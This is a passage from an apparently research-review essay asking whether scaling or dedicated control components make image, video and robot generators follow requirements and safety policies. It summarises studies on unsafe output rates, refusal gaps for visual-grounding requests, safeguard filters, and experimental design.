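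This evidence does not support the strict claim, although a threefold increase is small and training did not teach the generator to refuse anything. The generator learned to draw what captions describe, so a larger model with that objective should, if anything, draw harmful descriptions more faithfully.

Cleaning the data was not enough either. Friedrich and colleagues removed every picture that any of four safety classifiers flagged, but 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. They suspect that the generator combines harmless things it has learned into harmful scenes. If so, compositionality, which users want, also lets a generator produce kinds of images that were removed from its training data. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, which is a form of dedicated control, did more. It lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6% for a generator trained on the ordinary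 cleaned data.

### When refusal fails to carry over

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests for text may not refuse them when the output takes another form. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 15,401 pairs of harmful requests in which one version asked for a written answer and the other asked the model to mark a point or draw a box on the picture. Across five models, the average refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for the marking requests, depending on the subject. Robots and software agents act on such marks, so the difference could matter outside chat.

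Adding safety instructions to the models' standing instructions did not close the gap. Fine-tuning worked much better. In two models, it raised the refusal rate for marking by 77 to 95 percentage points on subjects included in training and by 64 to 85 points on a subject kept out of training. Wrongful refusals showed only a limited rise, and the models could still mark harmless things correctly. Training the model itself can therefore generalise to new subjects, but general training and the usual safety training alone had not covered this form of output.

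### What the use of safeguards proves

OpenAI's figures are good evidence that separate safeguards are useful now. In the instant-mode test, the safeguards would have reduced the share of violating pictures from 22.0% to under 1%. The company is still adding to them. Images 2.6 appeared in November 2026 with another system card, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. That month, OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

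The use of these safeguards doesn't show that general training could never provide the same control. A company may keep a filter around a generator that has become quite reliable, because even rare failures are damaging and the filter catches some of them. A filter also lets the company change its rules without retraining the generator. The two approaches also overlap, since a safety model that reasons about pictures and policies relies on abilities that general training improves.

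A better argument that some dedicated control will always be needed is that rules about political satire or pictures of celebrities are choices. *OVERT* suggests that some differences between Google's and OpenAI's refusals come from different policies. A model can't learn which policy its owner has chosen, however much web data it trains on, so somebody has to state it. But a sufficiently capable general model might need only the written policy. It would then refuse by following the company's instructions over the user's. The failure of safety instructions in the tests by Gatys and Palaskar suggests that the models they used were not yet capable enough.

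Separate safeguards also work only while the company runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters around it, so Friedrich and colleagues consider safety measures taken during training more durable. Fine-tuning can weaken even those measures. When the researchers fine-tuned their cleanest generator on attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe, its rate of unsafe output on the test prompts rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

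## Experiments that would separate scale from dedicated control

Friedrich and colleagues trained one image generator at two sizes to see whether size made its output safer. Most other evidence about control comes from finished models that differ in many ways at once. To determine whether scale is enough or dedicated control is needed, researchers need experiments in which the two views predict different results.

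### What each view predicts

Let *control error* be the share of requests on which a model misses a stated requirement. If it behaves like the losses in scaling laws, it falls with training compute C as

e(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

E is again the part that no amount of compute removes, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks.

| | If scale alone is enough | If dedicated control is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Error as compute grows | falls to whatever level users need | levels off above that level |
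| Out-of-distribution requests | error falls there too, perhaps later | error stays high while familiar requests improve |
| Gain from an added control component | shrinks to nothing as the base model grows | stays the same or grows |

Under the loose claim about general training, the expected results are much the same as in the middle column, but researchers can improve the data, architecture and reasoning as well as the size. An intermediate result is also possible, in which the error has no floor but falls so slowly that nobody could afford the compute needed. Scale would then be enough in principle, but people would still use a dedicated control component.

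Whether a gain shrinks depends on how one measures it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, generated many pictures for each GenEval prompt and had a judging model pick the best. This raised the score of the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 42% to 87%, and that of their own 4.8-billion-parameter model from 81% to 96%. The gain shrank from 45 points to 15, which looks like a point for scale. But the error fell about 4.5-fold in both cases, from 58% to 13% and from 19% to 4%. The factor seems the better measure, because halving the error lets a user include about twice as many requirements, whatever the starting point. (The judge had learned from labels made by GenEval's own scorer, which had drifted, so both gains may be too large.)

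### Why new products cannot settle the question

Successive image generators usually differ in size, data, architecture and tools all at once. If one release misses 20% of requirements and the next misses 5%, the improvement has several possible causes, and comparing more such releases would not separate them.

For the same reason, Marcus's prediction about 2027 will not settle whether scale alone is enough. If the easy failures disappear, an added checker may have removed them, and if they remain, an advocate of scale can say the models were still too small.

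### A better design

A decisive experiment would train models with the same recipe at several sizes, with and without the control component at each size. Four or more sizes spanning at least a thousandfold range of compute would show whether the error is levelling off. Researchers should plot a separate curve for each kind of requirement, since scale may help with some and not others. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found that a larger text encoder improved overall performance but barely helped with counting or negation.

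The model with a dedicated control component and the plain model should use the same total compute. If the component adds 10% to training compute, the plain model should get 10% more training. Checking pictures also uses compute, although *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly counted only the generator's steps. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), generating a picture took 800 milliseconds and one checking model took another 500 to check it. At that rate, the generator alone could make sixteen pictures in the time it takes to make and check ten.

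Both versions should also start from the same request. If a control component receives a pose map or the correct answer, it has information the plain model lacks, so its success would not show that the component itself was necessary.

A program should write the test prompts by rule after training has finished, so that nobody can have trained on them. It could, for instance, draw two numbers, two colours and a spatial relation at random. Some prompts should use combinations that the researchers kept out of the training data, and others should use numbers larger than any in it.

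Ordinary code should do as much of the scoring as possible. A scorer used to measure an error rate of 0.1% must be wrong far less than once in a thousand pictures, and no current object detector is reliably that accurate on photographs. Simulated scenes with known colours and positions make this accuracy possible, though they are less realistic. The test also has to be large. A model must pass about 3,000 prompts without a failure before one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.1%. Reliably distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes more than 20,000 prompts per model.

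### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A plain model has a control error of 20%, the error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and the user needs an error of at most 0.1%. The error must therefore fall by a factor of 200, which takes about 7.64 tenfold increases in compute (log₂ 200), or about 44 million times the original compute.

If each tenfold increase in compute halves the error, a control component that cuts the error from 20% to 2% has the same effect as log₂(10) = 3.3 tenfold increases, or about 2,100 times the compute. Reaching 0.1% would still take another 4.3 tenfold increases, or about 21,000 times the compute. The component therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reach 0.1%, but doesn't remove the need for scale.

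Everything then depends on what happens at larger sizes. The table compares a component whose benefit lasts with one whose benefit fades.

| Compute | Plain model | Lasting component | Fading component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.03% | 0.31% |

The two components look identical at the smallest size. At a thousand times the compute, the one whose benefit fades with scale only halves the error, as a tenfold increase in compute would. At a million times the compute, it no longer reduces the error.

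Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this kind of measure the *compute-equivalent gain*. They surveyed additions to finished AI systems, such as tool use and better prompting, and estimated that most were worth more than five times the training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute. In their small language models, replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer was worth 7.9 times the compute at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one. Most later refinements gave a constant gain. A measurement at one size therefore doesn't show whether a gain is constant or grows with scale.

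### A Rubik's Cube on video

*Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment in video. Its generator receives a picture of a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube and a list of nine moves, and must produce a video of those moves. The camera shows only three faces, with 12 of the 24 stickers. Stickers leave view and come back somewhere else, so the model has to keep track of the hidden ones. After each move, a program compares the colours in the frame with the simulator's, and the frame is correct only if all 12 visible stickers match.

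Guo and colleagues used one recipe to train models from scratch at seven sizes, from 20 million to about 1 billion parameters, on up to 8 million videos. They measured compute in petaflop-days (PF-days), each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Scale helped a great deal, and the largest model got 83.7% of frames right after 3.14 PF-days. But at about 0.1 PF-days, it got only 0.3% right, while the 70-million-parameter model got 44.6%.

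Loss predicted these differences poorly. After training on 1.5 million videos, the largest model had a lower loss than the 70-million-parameter model but got only 3.67% of frames right, compared with the smaller model's 41.00%. Adding training data without enlarging the model also had diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 8 million videos raised the 120-million-parameter model's accuracy from 48.11% to 49.33%. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) reports that Wan2.2's accuracy also levelled off short of perfect as it was trained on more reasoning videos.

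Guo and colleagues then added a component to their smallest model. The component predicts the colours of all 24 stickers from the moves and the video so far, and passes its predictions for the 12 visible ones to the step that draws the next frame. The simulator supplies the correct colours only during training. With the same 3 million videos, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. The 550-million-parameter model without the component reached 67.1%, but used about 30 times as much compute as the small model with it (1.33 PF-days compared with 0.0445).

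This is strong evidence that dedicated control can take fewer resources than scale. It doesn't show that dedicated control is necessary, because only the smallest model had the component, and the gain might fade at a billion parameters. The component was also trained on the simulator's colour labels, which the plain models didn't have, and it works only for this cube.

The curve is also inconclusive, because its forecast depends on which part is fitted. Guo and colleagues fitted power laws to two parts of it to estimate how much compute the plain models would need to get 98% of frames right. Fitting the middle third of the best results gave 420,000 PF-days, while fitting the final third gave 24. They call these figures illustrative. On the first fit, a component that cut the error tenfold would have the same effect as using about 39,000 times the compute. On the second, it would have the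 same effect as using only about 9 times the compute.

Design mattered as well as size. Among models with about 95 million parameters trained on the same million videos, a wide, shallow network got 37.22% of frames right and a narrow, deep one got 3.67%. This result favours the loose claim over the strict one.

### Other comparisons with and without a component

The 100 test sequences for the cube were new but otherwise resembled the training sequences, so they didn't test out-of-distribution control. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran an out-of-distribution test in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They trained small image generators on simulated scenes and held out some combinations, such as a certain number of spheres in a certain colour. Every number and every colour still appeared in training. The more combinations they held out, the worse the models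 did on them. Training on ten times as many pictures helped but didn't stop the decline. The study did not vary model size, so it tests the strict claim only for data. Placing the spheres on a loose grid in the training pictures greatly improved counting.

The best study at equal compute is Han and Zhang's *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (2026), and its main result goes against dedicated control. They trained 18 pairs of small generators to draw two or three coloured shapes. In each pair, one model drew directly from the text, and the other used a planner that first predicted each shape's position and size. The direct models got extra training to match the planner's compute. Shapes drawn by the direct models overlapped the correct areas slightly better, at 0.738 compared with 0.722. The planner model did better in four of the 18 pairs, so a researcher who trained only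 one pair could have reached the opposite conclusion.

When Han and Zhang replaced the planner's predicted positions and sizes with the correct ones, overlap rose to 0.752, and all 18 planning models improved. The drawing network was able to use a good plan, but the planner's mistakes outweighed the benefit of planning.

Their test of the much larger Qwen-Image came out differently. Giving each of two objects its own region raised the number of successful tasks from 166 to 190 out of 192 when a fixed rule chose the regions, but only to 169 when a language model chose them. Regions that lay close together also made a written instruction less effective. In a further test, adding a sentence that asked for a minimum gap between the objects raised success by 37 points without regions, but by only 7 points with close regions. A component that improves one form of control can evidently weaken another,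 so a fair test should include requests the component was not built for.

Xie and colleagues varied both the size of their image generator and its training. They fine-tuned three sizes of the model on pictures that closely matched their captions, which added a training stage but not a separate component.

| Parameters | GenEval before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 64% | 68% |
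| 1.6 billion | 66% | 69% |
| 4.8 billion | 69% | 72% |

Fine-tuning reduced the error by roughly a tenth at every model size, so its benefit hardly shrank over an eightfold range. The smallest model with fine-tuning almost matched the largest without it. However, the differences are only a few points, and the largest model was expanded from the 1.6-billion-parameter one rather than trained from scratch. In *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), three model sizes trained on the same limited data scored 61%, 58% and 61%. The paper suggests that the smallest had already learned most of what it could about composition from that data.

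*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of getting the robot policy π0 to follow oddly worded instructions. One trained π0 on many more wordings, using 16 times the base policy's training compute. The other used 3.8 times the base policy's training compute to train a separate verifier, which picks the best of 40 candidate movements.

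| System | Success, familiar scenes | Success, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 with more wordings | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with verifier | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| π0 with both | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The verifier produced better results and required less training. With the better-trained policy, its gain rose from 15.5 to 21.5 points in familiar scenes but fell from 31.3 to 13.3 points in unfamiliar ones. The training figures don't include the computation needed to generate and check 40 movements at a time. The policy's size stayed the same.

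Search during generation does not always make up for a small model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) compared three sizes of an image generator at equal compute per picture. With a small budget, a medium-sized model with search beat the largest one, but the smallest model's initial quality was too low for search to close the gap. The comparison measured image quality, so the result may not carry over to control.

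### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A component may help because the base model lacks some information, or because the model has the information but doesn't use it, as some vision-language models did with an animal's extra leg. Even a perfect set of curves would not distinguish these explanations. A probe can detect the information, and an intervention can test whether the model uses it by changing the relevant internal state and checking whether the output changes to match.

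If the probe fails, the information is probably missing, and the remedy is better data, a larger model or an outside source. If the probe succeeds but the intervention has no effect, more knowledge won't help much, and developers should train the model to use what it has. If both succeed and the output is still wrong, the state may hold the wrong value. Han and Zhang's corrected plans are an example of this, because the drawing network responded properly once it received the right positions.

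In *Planning and Rendering in Concert*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) probed a system that draws pictures containing text. A 2-billion-parameter planner decides where each piece of text goes, and a 4-billion-parameter network draws it. Before joint training, a probe could read the planned positions from the planner's states with a median error of 45 pixels in pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but the overlap between the drawn text and its planned boxes was only 0.49. Joint training with an explicit penalty for wrong coordinates reduced the probe's error to 2 pixels and raised the overlap to 0.92. Training the planner with only the drawing loss made both measures worse. The finished system drew 82.9% of words correctly, about the same as the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image at 83.0%, although Qwen-Image is a general model and this system specialises in text.

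Guo and colleagues narrowed down the cause of the errors in their cube videos without examining the model's internals. By the ninth move, an earlier version performed the requested turn 80.6% of the time but showed the right colours only 0.3% of the time, so it was usually making the right turn on a cube with the wrong colours. In another early version, showing all six faces raised accuracy after the ninth move from 1% to 88%. A network with 2.8 million parameters that predicted colours directly, with no video, got 99.85% of 20-move sequences entirely right. So the rule is easy to learn, and the hard part is remembering hidden stickers while generating video. This fits the success of the added component, which had to learn to predict the hidden colours as well as the visible ones.

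### What would count against each side

The strict claim that scale alone is enough would be weaker if control error levelled off over several tenfold increases in scale while the loss kept falling, or if held-out combinations stayed hard as familiar ones became easy. It would also be weaker if a dedicated control component cut the error by the same factor at every model size.

The case for dedicated control would weaken if plain models matched models with a control component at equal total compute, including on held-out combinations. Han and Zhang's small generators are already one such result. If better data or a new architecture closed the gap without a dedicated component or a larger model, that would count against both sides and support the loose claim. The case for grounding also requires that a component that tracks objects outperform one of equal size and compute trained on scrambled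 labels.

If the results go against them, advocates of scale can always say that the models were too small, and advocates of dedicated control can say that the control component was badly built. Both sides should therefore specify the range of compute and the component before training starts.

A good first step would be to repeat the cube experiment with the sticker predictor at all seven sizes and test the models on sequences longer than nine moves. Guo and colleagues convert the 3.14 PF-days used for their best result to about 150 hours on a single H100 chip, so a university laboratory could afford the experiment.
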